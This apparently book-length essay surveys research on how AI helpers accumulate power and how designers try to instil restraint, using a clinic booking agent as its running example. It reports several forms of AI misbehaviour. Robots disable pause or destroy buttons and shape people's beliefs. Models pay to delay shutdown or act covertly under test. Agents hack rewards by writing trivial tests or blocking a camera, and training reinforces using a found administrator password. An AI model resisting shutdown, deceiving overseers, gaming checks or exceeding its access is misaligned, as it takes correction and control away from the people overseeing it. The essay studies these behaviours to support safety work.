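A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives similar formulas from a list of requirements. For example, adding an all-powerful person to the population shouldn't change the total, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise it, as long as the stronger person doesn't end up the weaker of the two. These requirements rule out a robot that makes a few people very powerful and counts the result as a success for humanity, at least if the robot's model includes everyone.

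### Refusing a pause and managing beliefs

Heitzig and Potham also found that their robot would sometimes prevent people from stopping it, which is less welcome. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In a worked example, a person can attain about 100 goals with the robot's help, and at each step the robot expects a 1% chance that the person will pause it and a 1% chance that the person will destroy it. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. But if the person could attain only about one goal without it, the robot disables both.

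The more people depend on this robot, the harder it is for them to stop it. A clinic that had forgotten how to schedule its own appointments would depend on a booking agent more than a clinic that had just installed one. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might later start acting at random or even working to reduce people's power. This would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

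The robot may also mislead people. In another example, two people each decide whether to push ahead or give way. If one pushes and the other gives way, the one who pushes is certain to reach her goal and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both give way, each has a 3/4 chance, and if both push, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. A robot that can shape their beliefs will make each of them expect the other to push. Both then give way, and the sum of 1/X falls from 10 to about 3.6.

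Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase people's total power. This seems too generous, because two people who act on false beliefs that a robot gave them have lost some control over what they do, and the measure doesn't count that loss. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the gap between what people expect of one another and what the robot predicts they will do.

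### Non-obstruction

Turner has proposed a more modest requirement, which he calls non-obstruction. It asks only that an AI leave people no worse off across a range of goals they might have. For each goal P in the range, we compare how well things would go, judged by P, if people had that goal and acted on it with the AI switched on, and how well they would go with it off. The AI is non-obstructive if

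value of P with the AI on ≥ value of P with the AI off, for every P in the range

Suppose the clinic wants full appointment books today but might later want to keep Fridays free for emergencies, or go back to a paper diary. A booking agent that changes course when the staff ask obstructs none of these goals, while one that fills the books well but can't be redirected obstructs both of the later ones. An agent can also obstruct a goal without resisting anyone. If the staff have lost the skill of running a diary by hand, the return to paper will go worse than if they had never used the agent.

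This gives a reason to want AI to be corrigible. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and doesn't manipulate them. People who can correct an AI can redirect it to whichever goal they turn out to have. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a version of corrigibility called shutdown instructability, and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy and avoidance of harm to the user. The paper also connects it to non-obstruction. Roughly, an agent that stays non-obstructive however people's values change must obey a request to shut down and leave people able to tell when to make one.

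Non-obstruction depends heavily on which goals the test covers. If it covers only what the clinic wants today, it doesn't measure whether the agent would obstruct goals the clinic adopts later. If it covers every possible goal, it includes the manager's wish to read the doctors' messages, and an agent that refuses to help her might fail. The test is also based only on results. A superintelligence that nobody could resist, but that always gave way when people changed their minds, would pass it, though by Sparrow's argument it would still dominate them.

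### Bystanders

Helping one person can leave another with fewer choices. A manager's scheduling assistant, for instance, might reserve the best meeting rooms so often that her colleagues can hardly arrange a meeting. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They measure it as the bystander's effective empowerment under a reference assistant minus their effective empowerment under the trained one. They prove the unsurprising result that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant helps the user in ways that disempower the bystander so often that the losses outweigh any gains elsewhere.

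Their experiments are more informative. They used 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
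|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability didn't always make things worse. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. But the ability to freeze people was disastrous when the assistant pursued a goal it had inferred. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop that movement.

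Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant never moved it because doing so never helped the user. This case also shows a weakness in the comparison, because an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck. A bystander can therefore count as disempowered without being worse off than with no assistant.

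The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward. Somebody has to decide how much each person counts, and a paying customer may not want the assistant to count strangers equally. One option is Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gives priority to whoever has the least power.

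### When more options are worse

The hovering copilot shows that keeping options open can defeat the purpose of having them. Myers and colleagues give a more human example, in which a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children for that reason. People often use their freedom to make commitments, and a measure based only on the options that remain counts every commitment as a loss. Heitzig and Potham's robot has some protection against this. It asks for confirmation before an irreversible act but eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could never attain a goal that requires the act.

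Long menus can also overwhelm people. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β is how reliably the person chooses. At β = 2, a person with six options picks the one they want about 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With twelve options, they pick it only 40% of the time, and their power falls to 0.95 bits. Power is highest with about e^β − 1 options, which is about six here.

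This is sensible advice for designing a menu, but it gives the assistant a reason to withhold options from people it thinks choose badly. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. With their numbers, the robot would provide the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any given step were below about one in a million. Few people would object to that, but a robot with the same objective might also withhold a motorcycle or a resignation letter if it expected the person to have fewer options afterwards. It might also help the couple thinking about a child less than they had hoped.

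### What the helper keeps

An agent whose goal is to empower people has as much reason to gather power as one whose goal is to fill appointments. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a general power-seeker, and say their method avoids this risk because it focuses on collaboration with people. Their assistant only suggests code, so it can gather little power, but a more capable agent with the same goal could gather much more.

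Heitzig and Potham show how this can happen without a wish for power. Their robot faces a row of boxes full of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot opens a box, hands over the switches that people can use, and goes on to the next box. It keeps the others because handing them over would take time and give people nothing they could use. Each box gives people some power and the robot more. The robot will use its own switches if the next box won't open until it does.

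This robot benefits people, claims no credit and competes with nobody, but it possesses a great deal. It meets only half of the standard in chapter 10 of the *Daodejing*, which is to produce without possessing. The robot that unlocked the door and moved aside comes much closer. It left the person to decide where to go, which is also close to the idea of naturalness. However, the *Daodejing* never recommends giving people as many options as possible, and chapter 3 recommends keeping people from wanting most of them. The engineers' ideal is more attractive on that point.

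Human empowerment measures how much people gain but not how much power the helper keeps, so that power needs a separate limit. A large enough benefit to people could outweigh a penalty on the agent's power, so it would be safer to require the robot to hand over or disable any switches it has no permission to keep. The robot would then open the boxes more slowly, and people would wait longer for some of their new options.

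## Influence that comes from being relied on

A helper can hand over all its controls and passwords and still become powerful if people lose the ability to manage without it. A clinic's booking agent, for example, could gain power this way without seeking it.

In the first month, a clinic's receptionist checks every booking its AI agent makes. The agent is nearly always right, so by spring she checks only the bookings that look odd. When a doctor wonders whether to open on Saturdays, she asks the agent because it has the most information about bookings, and before long she passes on its answers without comment. The clinic then lets it decide who gets a cancelled slot. She gradually forgets which patients can't manage the stairs and which doctor always runs late, and a colleague who joins in autumn never learns these things. After a year, going back to booking by hand would mean weeks of mistakes.

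None of these steps was foolish. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes the same pattern in medical training, where each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, but repeated delegation wears away the skill.

One way to measure the agent's influence is by how much harm the clinic would tolerate before switching it off. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that switching it off after one month would create 20 hours of extra work for the staff, and switching it off after a year would create 200. If, after a year, the agent began to favour patients who are easy to schedule, the clinic would have reason to keep it as long as the harm seemed smaller than 200 hours of work, which is ten times the limit after the first month.

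### A model of growing reliance

Even a helper that only gives advice can gain influence this way. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, represents reliance by a number ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after every message:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message encourages reliance. If someone follows the advice 20% of the time, with δ at 0 and η at 0.1, the next value is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 28%.

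Oberman then considers an adviser that is rewarded for approval. It can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that flatters the person or makes them more dependent. The less useful answer lowers approval now, but people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly later. In Oberman's example, a dependence-building message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 and, starting from no reliance, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round conversation and 0.102 in a 16-round one, so the best policy builds dependence only in the 16-round conversation. If the conversation never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the policy that earns the most reward keeps building dependence until the person follows about 47% of the adviser's advice. At a discount factor of 0.99, the figure is about 90%.

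This adviser seeks influence only because influence brings approval, much as the can-collecting robot seeks energy. But the model probably understates how easily influence grows, because the most helpful answers in it create no reliance. In Oberman's own example, a driver comes to rely on directions without being flattered, and stops checking them because they are usually right. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

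### From one clinic to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to humanity without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
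3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Failures spread from one system to another, since money can buy political influence, for instance, and politics can bring in more money.
6. If enough of these systems fail together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens.

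Step 2 is the most original. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so firms need people as workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Step 3 is a prediction. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking.

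Critics mostly attack the move to step 6. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and governments could still tax them. The likelier result is that a few owners and officials hold most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that citizens who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer needs them. This is a good reason to doubt that redistribution would protect ordinary people, but it doesn't show that the owners would lose power too. The owners might lose it if they kept their titles but merely approved what their systems proposed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such a case, where people keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but cautions that dependence doesn't have to end in disempowerment.

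According to the same critique, handing over decisions might not be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might decide better. But people would need some way to find out if it stopped doing so. The critique's other objection is that a slow problem should leave time for a response. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organized against technologies and redirected them.

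I agree with Jedlička that the process would not be smooth. But strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts sometimes succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. If step 3 of the argument is right, resistance becomes less effective the longer people wait, so the extra time in a slow process helps less than it seems.

### What happens to people who rely on AI

There is little direct evidence about whole societies, but some about individuals. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or act in ways that don't fit their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in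 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to say so. But the researchers saw only single conversations and had no comparison group, so they can't say how the same people would have fared without Claude.

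Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval, though people who already like Claude may be more inclined both to defer to it and to rate it well. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted against their values but higher when they had adopted false beliefs, apparently because people notice a message they regret sending more easily than a false belief.

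Only experiments can show that AI use causes a loss of ability. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the first part of a set of problems and then lost it without warning. Everyone did the last three problems alone. The effect size is the difference between the two groups in the share of problems solved, divided by the typical spread between people.

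| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with an AI assistant could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest, and the effect shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance. Still, all three experiments show that people did worse alone after about ten minutes of help. They don't show how long the effect lasts, because the final problems came immediately after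 the help ended.

Evidence from workplaces is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that this result is contested because there were only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. *Brainrot* (2026) summarizes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers, in which those with AI understood and debugged code less well, especially if they used it passively, and were not significantly faster. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters described no longer deciding deliberately which tasks to delegate, which is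 itself a professional skill, though others had used AI to learn new things.

This kind of influence could affect many people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the survey can't establish whether AI use made them lonelier or lonely people were more likely to seek it out. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced human company for most of them. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 10% of American adults, and 20% of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

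### Whether chosen reliance counts as accumulation

Nobody forced these people to ask for advice, and reliance can be a sensible choice. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. That person has lost a skill without losing any control over where to go.

But people can agree to each step without agreeing to the result. The receptionist agreed to skip one check and then another, but nobody asked her whether the clinic should become unable to run its own diary. A fair test is whether the people who rely on a helper could still leave it with no more difficulty than they would have accepted at the start. If they couldn't, the helper has gained more influence than its task required, which is accumulation even if the helper did nothing to encourage it. Whether the helper is also to blame depends on whether it could have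 foreseen this and offered them a way to stop relying on it.

A doctor has a great deal of influence over a patient. She controls which medicines he can get and much of what he understands about his own body. But her influence mostly passes the test, because he can ask for a second opinion and take his records elsewhere, and a licensing body can stop her from practising.

A search engine is easier to leave because a rival is a few keystrokes away, and users can open the pages it lists and judge them. It influences users through the order of its results, because the pages they don't scroll down to see are much harder for them to check.

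An AI adviser might be better than any human expert on questions where every other source of advice relies on the same model. People could still check its forecasts against events, but they couldn't check whether an option it never mentioned would have been better, and a second opinion wouldn't be independent. They would be free to stop using it but would have no way to tell when they should. This adviser would fail the test even if its advice were excellent and everyone had chosen to consult it.

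### The benefactor nobody notices

The best ruler in chapter 17 of the *Daodejing* leaves people believing they did everything themselves. This is attractive for a helper because people who credit themselves may keep trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that people give up sooner partly because they never find out what they can do alone.

However, someone who wrongly believes that she worked alone hasn't found that out either. Suppose the booking agent quietly repairs the receptionist's double bookings every evening. She thinks she never makes any, until the agent breaks down and three patients arrive for the same appointment. Suppose also that the agent always moves whichever patient is least likely to complain. She would object if she knew, but like the best ruler's subjects, she can't contest a decision she hasn't heard about.

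Non-contention requires a helper not to claim credit, but it doesn't require the helper to hide what it did. The agent could record that it moved a patient to 10.15 because two bookings overlapped, and state the rule it used to choose that patient. This record claims no credit and lets the receptionist dispute the decision. A helper that hides what it did to seem modest gives up praise but keeps its influence, and it may gain more influence if the passages on winning by yielding are right.

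Disclosure has drawbacks too. A record of 200 small changes a day will go unread, and a shorter one gives the agent power over what the staff see. Showing people how competent the agent is may also make them defer to it more. The best approach is probably to report the decisions that the staff might have made differently and let them look up the rest.

### Teaching, referring and handing work back

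A helper can reduce reliance by teaching people instead of doing the work for them. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues cite better evidence from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version that guided students through the work partly prevented this. A good tutor may even leave people more able than before. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed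 active learning in class.

But people often want the answer. In the same fractions experiment, 61% of those with an assistant used it mainly for answers. Making help slightly less convenient may reduce this. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more when it cost them less. Their later performance was more closely related to how much they had still thought for themselves than to how often they had asked. This suggests letting people try first, though Liu and colleagues doubt that such changes will be enough while a complete answer is always available. Having to try first also wouldn't suit a receptionist who needs help with scheduling while people are waiting at the desk.

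Pointing people to other sources takes less time, but may fail with those who need it most. In *Who's in Charge?*, some of the most dependent users dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, or avoided them despite Claude's recommendation. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe dependence had little or no human support left, so a referral may send them to help they don't have.

Designers can also limit the relationship itself. Oberman shows that erasing an adviser's influence often enough, for instance by wiping its memory, removes the incentive to build dependence, as in the 15-round conversation. A fixed cap on how far people follow the advice limits what they can lose later. Both measures also cut off useful help. For example, an assistant with no memory has to ask every patient about the stairs again. Neither measure undoes past harm or restores lost skills.

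*AI as Teammate* recommends bringing back practice as the remedy for lost skills. The receptionist could run the diary herself one morning a week, with the agent switched off. If she filled 95% of 30 slots where the agent would have filled 98%, the clinic would lose about one appointment each week. The staff would stay in practice and find out every week whether they could still manage without the agent.

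## Goals and training methods meant to produce restraint

A clinic that handles its own bookings one morning a week depends less on its booking agent, but the agent still has the same reasons to seek administrator rights. Designers can try to change those reasons by giving the agent a goal that extra power does little to advance. They can also train it not to take extra power even when that would help it reach its goal. Both approaches differ from attainable utility preservation, which keeps the agent's goal but penalizes gains in ability.

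### Settling for good enough

A satisficing agent accepts any result above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. This resembles the advice in chapter 44 of the *Daodejing* to know what is enough. If a booking agent's threshold is a diary 95% full, and it already fills 98%, it doesn't need administrator rights.

But it has no reason to refuse them either, since a plan that includes taking the rights also fills at least 95% of the diary. Turner and Tadepalli model a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all the options worth at least the threshold. In the earlier example, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 are assigned in some order to being off, sorting post and watering plants. Suppose the threshold is 3. If being off is worth 0, the agent always stays on. If being off is worth 10 or 5, exactly one of the jobs also meets the threshold, so the agent stays on half the time. Averaged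 over the six possible orders, the agent is off one time in three, as often as an agent that always picks the best option.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficers tend towards the larger set of options for most goals, under conditions like those in their other results. The same holds for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and even for agents that minimize reward. This shows that designing an agent not to maximize reward isn't enough to rule out power-seeking, but like the other counting results, it can't be used to predict what an agent with a carefully chosen goal will do.

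*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also mentions the worry that a satisficer might build a second agent that maximizes, because maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilization as a more exact form of satisficing. The designer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. It imitates people when q = 1, and in the limit as q approaches 0, it always takes the action it ranks highest among those a person might take.

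Suppose a forgotten holiday block has left a morning empty, and that receptionists handle such mornings as follows. The numbers are made up.

| What the receptionist does | Mornings out of 1,000 | Appointments filled |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the morning empty | 500 | 0 |
| Asks a doctor to lift the block | 400 | 6 |
| Asks a doctor, then rings the waiting list | 99 | 8 |
| Logs in as the administrator | 1 | 10 |

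A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the best 100 of these mornings, which consist of one administrator login and 99 rounds of telephone calls. It therefore logs in as the administrator 1% of the time. On average it fills about 8 appointments, compared with about 3.2 for the receptionists. An agent that maximized appointments would fill 10 and log in as the administrator every time.

A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as people do. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what people would cause, or ten times at q = 0.1, even if the designer left the harm out of the goal and doesn't know what it is. A quantilizer will also rarely build a maximizer, as long as people rarely do.

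However, small probabilities add up over repeated choices. If the clinic has 250 such mornings a year and the agent chooses afresh each time, it has about a 92% chance of logging in as the administrator at least once, and a single login may be enough for it to keep the rights. The receptionists would log in that way at least once in about 22% of years. Treating the whole year as one action doesn't help, because ten times 22% is more than 100%, so the limit wouldn't restrict how likely the agent is to log in as the administrator during the year. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

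A quantilizer also reproduces the habits of the people it samples from. If the clinic's staff all share the administrator's password, the agent will use it too. If the designer replaces human behaviour with a distribution that gives every option the same probability, Turner and Tadepalli's result applies again, and the agent tends towards the larger set of options for most goals.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three games whose scores did not match the designer's real aim. In one, the score for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximized the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games when judged by the real aim. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other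 two.

One of those two was a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee requires that an action's score never fall below its true value by more than a fixed amount. It also assumes a perfect quantilizer, whereas Carey's programs had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games. These results give little reason to expect the guarantee to hold in a working clinic.

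### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Gathering power usually costs something now and pays off later, so an agent that cared only about its next reward would have much less reason to do it. Such an agent would also be bad at any job that needs planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the planning but leave it to an overseer. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In training, the agent learns to take the action with the highest value of

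immediate reward + approval

and nothing that happens afterwards counts towards that action. The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. It has to depend on whether the plan looks good in advance, and not on how things turned out.

Suppose the booking agent spends Monday getting administrator rights, which help it fill more appointments from Tuesday on. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, rewards Monday's action for the later appointments. Under MONA, the reward for that action depends only on the overseer's judgment of it on Monday. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present ones.

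MONA's immediate rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent may still learn to make a bad action sound good. If the overseer thinks a booking agent should have administrator rights, the agent will learn to take them. MONA therefore produces an agent about as restrained as its overseer, much as a rule requiring the agent to ask permission would.

Farquhar and colleagues were mainly concerned with reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards if the tests were correct and if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

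In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected this. The agent could instead block the camera and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the original data that agents with ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time. MONA agents never cheated, and they completed the intended task 99.9% of the time.

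Those agents had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with a program that had learned to predict which actions lead to cheating. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The agents may have needed more training, since Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result leaves open whether an imperfect overseer can produce an agent that is both honest and useful.

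The overseer's independence from results also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to do with the agent's work, the agent cheated again. But an overseer who can't learn from results will reject some good plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, and because AI systems could then do only limited harm, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

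### No preference about when to stop

Many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown because it can achieve more by running longer. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing the preference for longer runs by giving the agent preferences only between runs of equal length. The booking agent would prefer a day with 20 appointments to a day with 15, and a week with 100 to a week with 90, but it would have no preference between any day and any week.

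Having no preference between them is different from valuing them equally. An agent that valued a 20-appointment day and a 100-appointment week equally would prefer a 21-appointment day to that week, but under Thornley's proposal the agent still has no preference. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no single scale of value can represent them. The agent chooses at random between lengths and then does the best it can within the chosen length.

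Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time when deciding what to do. In a made-up example, an agent has an equal chance of running for a day and filling 20 appointments or running for a week and filling 100. It could interfere with its off switch to raise the chance of a week to 90%, but it would then fill two fewer appointments however long it ran. Interfering would raise the expected number of appointments from 60 to 90, so an agent that maximized appointments would do it. Thornley's agent compares 18 with 20 and 98 with 100, finds interference worse in both cases, and leaves the switch alone.

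To train agents like this, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays many rounds that look identical to it, collecting coins. In round i, a coin of value c earns

d^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here d is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of lengths available, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, and m is the most coin value it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose d is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, a coin earns 0.9² = 0.81 times its basic reward c/m if the agent chooses the longer length again, and about 1.23 times if it chooses the shorter one. The agent can't alternate on purpose because it can't tell the rounds apart, so its best policy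 is to choose each length half the time.

The most recent results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* include tests of two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models on prompts that offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then tested them on 500 prompts of a new kind, in which a model could make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score for any given length.

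| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training had included no choices about giving something up to delay shutdown, so what the models learned carried over to a new kind of choice, though imperfectly. They still sometimes gave something up to delay shutdown, which a fully neutral model would never do, and Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even where doing so improved its score for every length. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

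Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that these agents give up too much. The researchers measure usefulness by how well an agent does given the run length it has chosen, so an agent that picks up the only coin in a short run gets the top score, however many coins a longer run would have offered. If the short run offered one coin and the long run 100, a neutral agent would average 50.5 coins, and a conventional one would get 100. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a man who concludes that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be richer if he didn't pay. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

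This is a real drawback when an agent has to decide how long to work. A clinic doesn't want its agent to choose at random whether to finish the week's bookings. But a non-contending helper isn't supposed to make that decision. If the staff set the length of the job, some of what Thorstad counts as lost performance is the agent leaving the decision to them. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and the researchers plan to test this.

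The method covers only survival, which is a more serious limitation for a non-contending helper. An agent with these preferences still prefers a year with administrator rights to a year without them if the rights let it fill more appointments. It might also create other agents for the same reason. Asked about this, the researchers conceded that the preferences alone don't prevent it, but said that an exact copy would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't go to extra trouble to create other agents secretly, so people could probably notice.

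### Written principles

Developers of the leading language models also try to instil restraint directly, with long documents that describe how a model should behave. Besides the hard constraints and the rule about oversight in its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways. It also hopes Claude will use the power it has with restraint, refuse power it shouldn't be granted, and behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The hope that Claude will refuse power is unusual because it extends to power that a principal offers.

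OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Its late 2025 versions forbid a model to pursue self-preservation, or the accumulation of computing capacity, data, credentials or other resources, as ends in themselves. That rule alone doesn't cover the usual case, such as the booking agent that seeks administrator rights only as a means. Another part of the Model Spec covers means by requiring an agent working on its own to stay within an agreed scope, which defines the subgoals it may pursue and the side effects that are acceptable. The scope must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless someone renews it. This comes close to the requirement that somebody other than the helper can decide when the task has ended.

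A document affects a model only once developers use it in training. Anthropic trains Claude to predict and understand the constitution, and uses it to write and grade training examples. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules so that the models recall the relevant rule and reason about it before answering.

The effect of such training can be large, at least in tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason from a short set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule. The model then acted covertly in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But it also became more likely to remark that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert action rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests. The tests also measured concealment, which is related to accumulating power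 but distinct from it.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

The same models also undergo reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which can work against restraint. A common method has a model attempt a task several times, compares the scores, and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Suppose the booking agent attempts the same simulated week four times and fills 30, 30, 30 and 38 appointments. In the last attempt, it found an administrator's password in an old message and used it. The average is 32, so training reinforces everything the agent did in that attempt, including using the password, and weakens what it did in the others. If the task is so hard that only attempts with extra access succeed, training reinforces only those attempts.

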